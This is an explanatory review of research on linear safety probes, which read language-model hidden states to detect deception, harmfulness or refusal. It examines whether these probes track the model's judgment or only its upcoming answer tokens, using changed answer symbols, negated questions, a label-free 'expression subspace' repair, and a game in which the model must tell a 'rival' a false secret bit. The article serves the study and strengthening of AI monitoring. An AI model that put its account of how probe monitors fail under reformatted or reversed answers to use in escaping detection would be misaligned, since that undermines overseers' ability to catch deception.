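# Do Safety Probes Read a Model's Decision or Only Its Answer Tokens?

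## What a probe measures and why the answer can mislead it

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and predicts something relevant to safety, such as whether the model is lying or about to refuse a request. Researchers build probes because a model's written reply can be false or evasive, and its internal activity provides a second source of evidence. Probes also need little compute and no change to the model. But the same activity produces the reply, so a probe with a high score may have picked up what the model has worked out about a question, or little more than the next word.

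### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta) and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the list, so the list after any layer is the sum of all the contributions up to that point, as Ding and Zhang explain in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026). The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, usually written h.

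After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The logits at the last position of the prompt are used to choose the first token of the reply, so that position is called the answer position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this is the only position in the prompt whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. That makes it an obvious place to put a probe. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) lists other approaches in current use, including probing the exact words of the answer and averaging the probe's scores over the whole reply.

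### How a linear probe scores a hidden state

Most safety probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

The weights w form a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The other way is to subtract the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference of class means because tuned probes carried over less well to new answer formats. This is plausible, since a tuned probe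 can fit any small regularity that separates its training examples, including one that exists only in their format.

The standard measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, a harmfulness probe might score two harmful requests, breaking into a neighbour's house (2.1) and forging a prescription (0.4), and two harmless ones, killing weeds on a patio (0.9) and baking banana bread (−1.3). There are four ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The burglary request scores above both harmless requests, but the forgery request scores above only the banana bread one. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

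The constant b doesn't affect AUROC, because adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.05 means that the probe has picked up something closely related to the label but ranks it backwards, so flipping the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.95. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) makes the same point about truth probes, arguing that a score far below chance when a model deceives does not show that the information is gone.

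Four kinds of safety probe recur in the literature. A deception probe should detect when the model is misleading its reader. A truthfulness probe should separate true statements from false ones, whoever wrote them. A harmfulness probe should identify requests or replies that could cause harm. A refusal probe should predict whether the model will decline to help.

These targets are correlated in ordinary data because models refuse many harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe can do well on one label by detecting another. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a linear probe on the first token of a model's written reasoning predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was between 0.763 and 0.878. This result concerns behaviour, and showing that a probe recognises harmful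 requests does not support the same claim. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), an audit of such methods, argues that detecting harmful input does not validate behavioural safety.

### The next word as a rival explanation

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes the basic confound for models that reason in writing. Just before a model names a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name, even if the model goes on to reject the candidate. Decoding the name with a probe at that moment therefore does not show that the model has decided anything.

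For yes/no replies the unembedding makes the point almost embarrassingly concrete. Write u_Yes and u_No for the parts of that matrix that produce the logits of "Yes" and "No". The model prefers "Yes" to "No" whenever

(u_Yes − u_No) · h > 0

The left-hand side is already a linear probe, with w = u_Yes − u_No and b = 0. (Models rescale the hidden state just before this step, which changes the weights a little but not the argument.) Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 requests, asks about each one, "Is this request harmful? Answer Yes or No", and the model is right 95% of the time. This direction then detects harmful requests with 95% accuracy, even if it holds no information about harm beyond the word the model is about to write. Any procedure that fits a probe to separate the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests is likely to find this direction, even if the researcher isn't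 looking for it.

The argument is exact only at the last layer. Earlier hidden states pass through more layers before they become words, and some evidence suggests that probes can read other things there. Ding and Zhang gave eight models 80 causal questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes/no replies were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. A linear probe at the answer position recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9% of the time, whereas a probe that only copied the coming word would have been wrong about as often as the models.

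Ding and Zhang also tried the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an earlier hidden state as though it were the last one. It scored only 0.500 to 0.583, so the signal was not yet in the form of an answer. However, they concede that their labels partly coincided with the format of the question, so the question format may explain some of the probe's success.

Another response is to probe earlier in the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed models for attributions such as whether a person acted voluntarily or with foreknowledge, and considered whether a probe at the final label might reflect only the selection of that label. Information about the attributions was already present at the last token of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. Probes there averaged 73.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 71.1% at the label.

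But a probe reading taken before the answer is also ambiguous, because it may reflect information about the case rather than a plan for answering it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) calls a probe at the final prompt token an "intent probe", on the view that it measures what the model plans to do. The name assumes that this view is correct, which needs to be shown.

### Judgment, commitment and stated answer

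A successful probe may be detecting the model's judgment, its commitment or its stated answer. The judgment is the model's internal assessment, for example that a request is harmful or a sum is correct. The commitment is a settled choice inside the model that governs the reply, whatever words the reply must use. The stated answer is what the model writes. A model that judges a sum to be correct might have to answer with "Yes", "True" or a letter. Jang and colleagues distinguish the judgment from the stated answer, which they call the "verdict".

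A model's judgment that a request is harmful does not necessarily determine whether it refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that skip some of their layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, but running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the model refused or complied.

There is also evidence that models choose an answer and its symbol in separate steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) tested two small open models on multiple-choice questions, shuffling the letters attached to the options while keeping the options in place, so that the winning content and the winning letter no longer matched. Probes could identify the winning content just after the last option, but could identify the matching letter only later, in the words that introduce the answer. It looks much as if the model commits to an answer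 and then translates it into a token. However, the probes were trained on the correct option, which is the model's own choice only when the model is right.

That reservation applies widely because nobody can label a model's judgment or commitment directly. Researchers train probes on the true answer or on the model's reply, then infer the judgment or commitment from what happens when the two differ.

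### Symbol changes and meaning reversals

The simplest way to separate a model's decision from its answer tokens is to change how the model must answer. A symbol change replaces the answer tokens but keeps the question the same. For example, Jang and colleagues ask "Is the proposed answer correct?" and have the model reply with Yes or No, with A for correct and B for incorrect, or with B for correct and A for incorrect. A meaning reversal changes the prompt so that the same judgment needs the opposite reply, for example by asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" or by telling the model that "No" means correct.

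The two kinds of change test for different things, because a yes/no probe can go wrong in more than one way. It may read the literal token "Yes", or it may read assent, meaning agreement with the question as worded, whatever symbol the model uses to express it. Assent is more abstract than a token, but it still concerns the reply, not the subject of the question.

Suppose a model always answers correctly, and a researcher fits a probe on the plain Yes/No question to detect correct proposed answers. The researcher then freezes the probe and applies it unchanged to the other formats. The table gives the AUROC that each ideal probe would reach.

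| What the frozen probe reads | Yes/No | A/B | B/A | Negated question (Yes/No) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reply that means "correct"* | *Yes* | *A* | *B* | *No* |
| The judgment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assent to the question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The literal token "Yes" or "No" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in the last column. As long as the question stays the same, judging the proposed answer correct and assenting to the question coincide on every item, so no choice of letters, digits or words can separate them. Only reversing the question's meaning does, because when the question asks whether the answer is incorrect, a correct answer calls for dissent, and the assent probe ranks every pair backwards.

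A little algebra shows the same for probes that mix the signals. Let J be +1 if the model judges the proposed answer correct and −1 if not. Let Q be +1 if it assents to the question and −1 if not. Let T be +1 if the next token is "Yes", −1 if it is "No" and 0 if it is a letter. Take a probe whose score is pJ + qQ + rT, with none of the weights negative:

- Yes/No: Q and T both equal J, so the score is (p + q + r)J.
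- A/B or B/A: Q equals J and T is 0, so the score is (p + q)J.
- Negated question: Q and T both equal −J, so the score is (p − q − r)J.

The letter formats can reveal r, but p and q appear in them only as a sum. Under negation, the ranking stays the same if p is larger than q + r and reverses if p is smaller. Real hidden states contain noise, so the measured AUROC changes gradually between 1 and 0 instead of jumping from one to the other.

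The table's value of 0.5 for the token probe holds only if the probe scores "A" and "B" alike. If the model represents "A" similarly to "Yes", the probe will do well on A/B and correspondingly badly on B/A, so a careful test includes both orders. The predictions also apply only to a frozen probe. A probe refitted on the negated question could learn that "No" now goes with correct answers and score 1 while reading only the token.

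Redefining "yes" and "no" tests something slightly different from negating the question. If "No" means "correct", a probe that detects the literal token will reverse its output, but a probe that detects abstract assent need not, because the model still agrees that the answer is correct and only says so with a different word. Negating the question is a cleaner test of assent, provided it is clear what "yes" means. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models used "yes" to affirm the verb in an average of only 22% of usable replies after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", compared with 99% after "Don't you think?" Asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" avoids most of this ambiguity because it changes only the adjective.

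Experiments are needed to establish how closely real probes match any of these rows. Even if a probe matches the first row in every case, that shows only that it tracks a judgment, which may or may not determine the model's reply.

### Readable information and used information

Before safety probes existed, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds structure in a model or learns the task by itself. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, and also on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or "selectivity", of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only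 4.5 points. Probes with nearly the same accuracy on the real task can therefore differ greatly in how much they memorise, which remains a good reason to prefer linear probes.

Later work adapts the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the same random label to all hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from position alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a floor, defined as how well simple features of the input already predict the label. For a harmfulness probe, a natural floor would be the performance of a classifier given only the words of the request.

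None of these controls shows whether a probe is reading the answer token. Random labels can reveal that a probe memorises, but the next word is already encoded in the hidden state, so a probe that reads it has nothing to memorise and will look selective. Comparing the probe with a floor computed from the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, since the model's reply may depend on the prompt in ways that no simple classifier reproduces. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in grammar, where a probe may seem to read grammatical categories when it actually reads the identity of words, because the two are highly correlated. The remedy is to break the correlation, and changing the answer format is an attempt to do this for the model's decision and its answer token.

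Even if a probe reads the right property, the model may not use that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the method itself. The researcher trains the probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's accuracy shows a correlation but not whether the model relies on the property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a comparable model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the same type of model started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to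 about 61%.

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene on the hidden states during a run and watch the behaviour. Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If v comes from a refusal probe and larger values of α produce more refusals, the direction has some influence on refusing. Ablation removes the component of h along v. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (v · h)v

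after which v · h′ is zero and a probe along v has nothing left to read. If the behaviour then changes, it depended on something along that direction. If it does not change, the model may still have the same information elsewhere, and according to *Refit the Probe* (2026) the ablation of a single direction is not a test of necessity.

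## The same judgment expressed as Yes/No, letters, digits, sentences and reversed answers

Jang and colleagues ran the frozen-probe test on real models, fitting on Yes/No and testing on ten other formats. They did this for three judgments:

- **Correctness.** A model answers a question and then has to say whether its own answer is correct. The questions come from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TriviaQA (trivia).
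- **Entailment.** The model says whether one statement follows from another, using examples from the ANLI dataset.
- **Safety.** The model says whether a reply is safe, using human-labelled examples from BeaverTails.

The main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With four correctness datasets, this makes sixteen model-dataset pairs. The correctness averages cover fourteen of them, because the other two had too few wrong answers to be useful.

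Each prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and then the instruction. The probe is the difference between class means at the last layer and the answer position, with the truth as the label. No question appears in both the training and the test data.

### Changing the symbols

The table gives average AUROCs for correctness. "Stated answer" is how strongly the model prefers the reply that means "correct" over the one that means "incorrect", measured in logits and scored against the truth.

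| Reply format | Stated answer | Frozen Yes/No probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| True/False | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| Correct/Incorrect | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| 1/0 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| A/B | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.804 |
| B/A | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Sentence | – | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| False means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.803 |
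| No means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.805 |

On A/B, B/A and sentence replies, the frozen probe scores on average within 0.009 of a probe fitted on that format. The gap is larger for some model-dataset pairs. For Mistral-7B on MMLU with A/B replies, the frozen probe scores 0.661 and the fitted probe 0.696.

The sentence format is the most informative. The two permitted replies are "The proposed answer is correct." and "The proposed answer is incorrect.", which share their first four tokens in all four models. The next token is therefore "The" whichever reply the model gives. A probe that could read only the next token would score 0.5, but the frozen probe scores 0.807, so it is reading more than that token. The model may, however, already be preparing the word "correct" or "incorrect".

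### Reversing the meaning

The frozen probe does much worse on the last three rows. Its AUROC falls from 0.815 to 0.650 when the question asks whether the answer is incorrect. Reversing the question in the same way lowers it from 0.866 to 0.504 on entailment and from 0.903 to 0.480 on safety, both no better than guessing. Refitted probes still do well, so the information is present but no longer lies along the direction the frozen probe uses.

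No single row of the ideal table fits these results. Under negation, a pure judgment probe would stay at 0.815 and the other two would drop to about 0.185. The average of 0.650 suggests a mixture, but results vary widely between models and datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the score barely changes, from 0.966 to 0.944. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, it falls from 0.859 to 0.174, almost a complete reversal.

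Part of the explanation is that the ideal table assumes models follow instructions. If a model ignores the word "incorrect" and keeps answering "Yes" for correct answers, the reply has not reversed, so the performance of a probe that reads the reply should not fall. Across their model and dataset pairs, Jang and colleagues found that the probe's performance tended to fall more when the model more often gave the reply that the reversed instruction required. The rank correlation was 0.62 for the negated question, 0.60 when "No" meant correct and 0.54 when "False" did.

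Two model-dataset pairs show the probe holding up better when the model failed to reverse its replies. Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well on TriviaQA, and its stated answers scored 0.853, but the probe collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to reverse its replies on MMLU, where its stated answers scored 0.351, and the probe fell only from 0.779 to 0.733. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K is an exception, since both its answers and the probe held up. Surviving a reversed format is a test of the probe only if the model actually reversed its replies, so anyone reporting such a result should report the replies too.

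Two comparisons suggest that the probe fails mainly because it picks up affirmative and negative words as well as the judgment, rather than abstract assent. If it picked up assent, defining "No" to mean correct should do little harm, but this lowers the probe's performance as much as negating the question does. Jang and colleagues also fitted a probe on labelled A/B and B/A states together. If that probe relied on assent, its score should fall when the question is negated, but it scored 0.794, close to the refitted probe's 0.805. The token "No" can't be the only cause, since "False" has nearly the same effect. This reading is tentative, because a model choosing between letters may not represent assent the way it does when it answers yes or no.

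It would also explain why the probe's score falls least with digits. For a Yes/No probe, having 0 mean correct is like switching from A/B to B/A. The question stays the same and neither symbol is a word of agreement or denial, so there is little to reverse. The models' stated answers still score 0.769 in this condition, so the result is not due to models ignoring the instruction. Digits are not completely neutral, though, perhaps because 1 and 0 conventionally stand for true and false. When 0 means "safe" on BeaverTails, the frozen probe scores 0.803 and a refitted one 0.894.

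### Fitting matters

These results are for a difference of class means. Logistic regression can give a quite different picture, depending on how strongly it penalises large weights. The parameter C sets the penalty, and a larger C means a weaker one. Jang and colleagues fitted the same Yes/No states with a range of values:

| C | Yes/No | Frozen, on A/B | Frozen, on B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
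| 0.0001 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

From the top row to the bottom, the Yes/No score hardly changes, while the B/A score drops from 0.80 to 0.62. The drop comes from how the probe was fitted, but a researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the model represents correctness differently for each set of symbols. Choosing C by the Yes/No score doesn't solve the problem, because that score peaks at C = 0.001, where transfer has already begun to decline.

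The top row behaves like a difference of means because a very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so every example gets a predicted probability near one half. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, training then adds each positive example's hidden state to the weights and subtracts each negative example's, all scaled by about the same amount. The resulting weights point along the difference between the two averages.

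Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar result when they moved probes between models instead of between formats. Logistic probes tuned on the source model scored 0.91 after transfer on XSTest, a dataset of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound unsafe, while probes based on class means scored 0.97. They attribute the gap to weakly penalised probes putting too much weight on directions in which the source data vary very little. Such directions can help separate the training examples without being informative on other data.

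The class-mean method works best with new symbols, but it does worse than a tuned logistic probe when meanings are reversed. Jang and colleagues report that the logistic probe scored 0.732 under the negated question, against 0.650 for class means, and 0.706 against 0.640 when "No" meant correct. One possible reason is that a class-mean probe includes every large difference between the two groups of states, and under Yes/No one of those differences is the reply the model is about to give.

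### Removing the reply from the probe

Jang and colleagues then tried to repair the frozen probe by finding the directions that depend on how the model must reply and removing them. They call these directions the expression subspace, and finding them takes no labels:

1. Take the same input under two instructions, a and b, and subtract one hidden state from the other. The input is the same, so the difference reflects the instruction.
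2. Do this for many inputs and several pairs of instructions. Within each pair of instructions, subtract the average difference, which removes any shift common to all inputs.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction along which the remaining differences vary most, then the next, and so on.
4. Keep the leading directions as the columns of a matrix E. The number kept is the largest for which two separate halves of the data give nearly the same subspace, typically eight.
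5. Replace the probe's direction w with (I − EEᵀ)w. The matrix EEᵀ picks out the part of w that lies inside the subspace, and subtracting it leaves the rest.

A two-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose the first coordinate carries the judgment and the second carries the reply. Suppose also that negating the question reverses the second coordinate and adds 5 to the first for every input.

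| Proposed answer | State under "correct?" | State under "incorrect?" | Difference | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 2) | (6, −2) | (−5, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Wrong | (−1, −2) | (4, 2) | (−5, −4) | (0, −4) |

The class-mean probe fitted under "correct?" is w = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It scores the right answer at 10 and the wrong one at −10. Under "incorrect?", the same probe scores the right answer at 2 × 6 + 4 × (−2) = 4 and the wrong one at 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 16, so the wrong answer now scores higher.

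The centred differences vary only along the second coordinate, so SVD returns the direction (0, 1). Removing it from w leaves (2, 0). The scores are now 2 and −2 under "correct?" and 12 and 8 under "incorrect?", so the right answer scores higher both times. The procedure used only the fact that the two states moved in opposite directions when the question changed, and did not need to know which answer was right.

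Without the subtraction in step 2, SVD would return the common shift of 5 instead of the swing of 4 in the reply, and the procedure would remove the judgment. The example also shows a weakness of AUROC, which measures only ranking. A threshold of 0 separates the two answers perfectly under "correct?", but both scores are above 0 under "incorrect?", so a monitor with that fixed threshold would still fail even though the ranking has recovered.

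For the correctness task, E came from five ordinary formats and from pairs of plain and negated questions about entailment and safety. It did not use the negated correctness question or the conditions where "No", "False" or 0 was the positive reply. For the other two tasks, the negation pairs came from correctness. The method therefore used negated questions, but never from the task being tested. The original probe used true labels under Yes/No, so only the subspace is label-free.

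| Task and condition | Frozen probe | After removing the subspace | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, No means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, False means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, 0 means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Entailment, negated | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

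The repair recovers nearly all of the lost performance. On average, about half of the original probe direction (0.507 of its squared length) lay inside the expression subspace, even though that subspace has only about eight of the thousands of dimensions. Removing that half does not reduce the AUROC under Yes/No, which is 0.815 before and 0.818 after.

Several controls make it less likely that this projection worked by luck. Removing a random subspace of the same size changes nothing. Removing the directions along which the hidden states vary most lowers the negated score by a median of 0.087. Two standard methods for erasing information about which instruction the model received change the negated score by at most 0.006, which makes sense because a shift that affects all inputs equally doesn't change their order. The method also doesn't depend on one set of phrases. With five new and unrelated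 wordings, the old probe and subspace score 0.792 under negation, compared with 0.804 for a probe fitted on the new wordings.

A more serious worry is that negation might change the judgment itself, so that the paired differences would contain judgment as well as expression. Jang and colleagues therefore re-estimated the subspace using only pairs in which the model's two replies expressed the same judgment. The median score under negation was 0.784, slightly below the 0.805 with all pairs but well above the frozen probe's 0.694.

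Symbol changes contribute little to the repair. A subspace estimated from only the five ordinary formats raises the negated score to just 0.733, while one estimated from only the negation pairs raises it to 0.801. For building a probe that must work on reversed questions, collecting such questions is therefore more useful than collecting many symbols. The probe fitted on labelled A/B and B/A states does almost as well, but needs labels in both formats.

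Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, address the confound in the training data. They append the word "True" or "False" to a model's answer and train a probe to detect whether that word is accurate. They pair both right and wrong answers with each word equally often, so neither the answer nor the word alone predicts the label, and the probe has to combine the two.

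This task is harder, and small neural networks reached AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.76 on questions from the training dataset. But on two other datasets, the networks beat conventional correctness probes in five of six comparisons. The conventional probes used hidden states from a different token, so Bhandari and colleagues cannot attribute the whole improvement to the balanced labels.

### The reply enters late

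The frozen probe's trouble with reversed meanings begins in the later layers. Jang and colleagues fitted a separate Yes/No probe at each of several depths:

| Depth | Yes/No | No means correct | Negated question | Negated, subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| One half | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Three quarters | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
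| Nine tenths | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Last layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The three conditions are almost indistinguishable at half depth but far apart by nine tenths. Probing in the middle of the model therefore protects against reversed formats with the smallest loss in AUROC, about 0.03 under Yes/No. When the prompt specified the reply format before asking the question, a probe could identify the format with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model began its reply, so the late divergence isn't caused by the instruction arriving late.

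### Choosing an option before its letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar sequence for multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They ran Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, on two versions of a question with the correct option in different places. Copying the state at the last position from layer 24 was enough to switch the letter. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the switch came only at layer 29. Before layer 29, the logit lens showed the model giving some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt.

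When the labels changed from letters to digits but the correct option stayed in place, layer 29 was again the important one. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's position and layer 29 the token that stands for it. Those layers are at about 75% and 91% of the model's depth, roughly the same range where the Yes/No probes above diverge. That experiment did not include Olmo 7B, so the match is only suggestive.

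*When Models Decide and When They Bind* also used patching to test whether the early signal for the winning option, which a probe can read just after the last option, controls the reply. Replacing the part of the hidden state that the probe reads had almost no effect on the answer letter when done at that position, and had a strong effect only when done at the opening bracket directly before the letter. The early signal therefore needs further processing before it determines what the model writes, which fits a two-stage account in which the model first selects an option and then binds it to a letter.

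A different probe in the paper detects, at the end of each option, whether that option is correct. The researchers transplanted this signal between two versions of a prompt that assigned the letters to different options. Matching options by letter recovered 87% of the original preference for the answer in Llama-3.2-3B and 45% in Qwen3-8B, while matching them by content recovered almost nothing. Some of the signal therefore depends on the letter well before the reply, so "content first, letter later" is a simplification even for these two small models.

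Park, Pyun and Jo's *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model chose. In the later layers, the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 56.7% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the correct-option probe was right 19.6 percentage points more often.

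A probe trained on correct answers can outperform the model by learning regularities of the dataset that the model's answers need not reflect, so the accuracy gap doesn't prove that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. On MMLU, where such regularities may be scarcer, the probe was at most 3.4 points more accurate than either of the two models tested. The geometry is better evidence than the accuracy gap that judgment and stated answer can occupy separate directions.

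### Steering under different symbols

To test whether the probe's direction influences the reply, Jang and colleagues added it at three quarters of the model's depth and measured how much this raised the logit of the reply meaning "correct" relative to that of the reply meaning "incorrect". Steering by one standard deviation of the training states along the direction raised the difference by 2.39 logits under Yes/No, 1.30 under A/B and 0.46 under B/A. Random directions had essentially no effect.

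The A/B and B/A formats differ only in which letter means "correct". If the effects of meaning and letter simply add, the direction pushes towards the meaning "correct" by the average of the two formats' figures, 0.88 logits, and towards the letter A by half their difference, 0.42 logits. So only slightly more than a third of the effect under Yes/No is independent of the symbols used, and the rest depends on particular words or letters.

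The steering effect also varies with depth. At half depth it is 0.61 for A/B and 0.49 for B/A, so it depends little on which letter means "correct". At nine tenths depth the B/A effect is slightly negative (−0.16), so steering towards "correct" makes the model less likely to give the letter that means it. Replies changed rather little even where the logits moved most. Going from one unit of negative steering to one unit of positive steering raised the share of "correct" replies by 9.3 percentage points under Yes/No and 2.7 under B/A.

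These runs used the original direction, including the half that belongs to the expression subspace. They show that the direction as a whole affects the reply, but not that the judgment part does so under a negated question. (Steering has more general limits as well.)

### Whose judgment the probe recovers

So far the labels have been the true answers. To test the model's own judgment more directly, Jang and colleagues fitted a probe to the model's Yes/No replies, removed the expression subspace, and applied the probe to the same inputs under the negated question. The probe predicted the model's earlier reply to the plain question with a median AUROC of 0.924, but predicted the reply the model was about to give to the negated question with a median of only 0.675.

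The two replies often expressed opposite judgments, and these cases are more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, the replies agreed only 22% of the time. On inputs where they disagreed, the probe still predicted the reply to the plain question with a median AUROC of 0.953. The hidden state that leads to one answer therefore also contains information that predicts the opposite answer the model gives to the plain question.

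This is good evidence that the probe is not reading the coming reply. It is weaker evidence that the model holds a judgment and misreports it, because some of what predicts the plain reply might be a property of the input, such as how hard the question looks. Much of the signal is present before the prompt asks whether the proposed answer is correct. A probe at the end of the proposed answer already reaches an AUROC of 0.741, which rises to 0.812 once the prompt asks about correctness.

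Some of the disagreements may also arise because "yes" is ambiguous, although the word "incorrect" leaves less room for ambiguity than negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions of this kind, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain questions.

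Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the truth of a model's answer from the model's opinion of it. The experiment used four models of up to 14 billion parameters and focused on right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that tracks truth should score the right answers higher, while one that tracks the model's opinion should score the wrong answers higher. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for its opinion, so the model was not about to output "Yes" or "No".

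Probes trained only on the truth about one subject, either mathematics or films, matched the model's opinion rather than the truth on the other subject in all eight comparisons. Lu selected cases in which the model was confident, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Even so, a probe trained to detect correct answers may well be detecting answers that the model believes are correct. Such a probe would be useful for finding out what a model has judged, but poor at catching wrong answers that the model believes are right.

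The experiments by Jang and colleagues cover only binary judgments, replies of one word or a short sentence, and models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Within that range, a frozen probe does not seem to be more reliable on larger models. Negating the question lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, but by no more than 0.03 in the much smaller OLMo-2-7B. Removing the expression subspace brought the probe's AUROC to within 0.01 of a refitted probe's in both models.

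## A game that separates the truth from the answer the model is told to give

With ordinary questions, nobody can be sure what a model has judged, so a change in a probe's score when the question is reversed is hard to interpret. Jayabahu avoids this problem with a game in which the prompt states the truth and only the required reply varies. The system prompt contains a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It must answer with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial.

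In one pair of trials, the system prompt sets an access flag to 1, and the user asks for the flag in a code where L stands for 0 and K for 1. The two prompts differ only in the word "ally" or "rival". Each trial has four labels:

| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, its opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
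| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The letter the model prefers, converted back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The changing code is in effect a symbol change on every trial. A probe that reads only the letter the model is about to give can recover almost no information about the bit, because K means 1 on some trials and 0 on others. Switching from ally to rival works like a meaning reversal.

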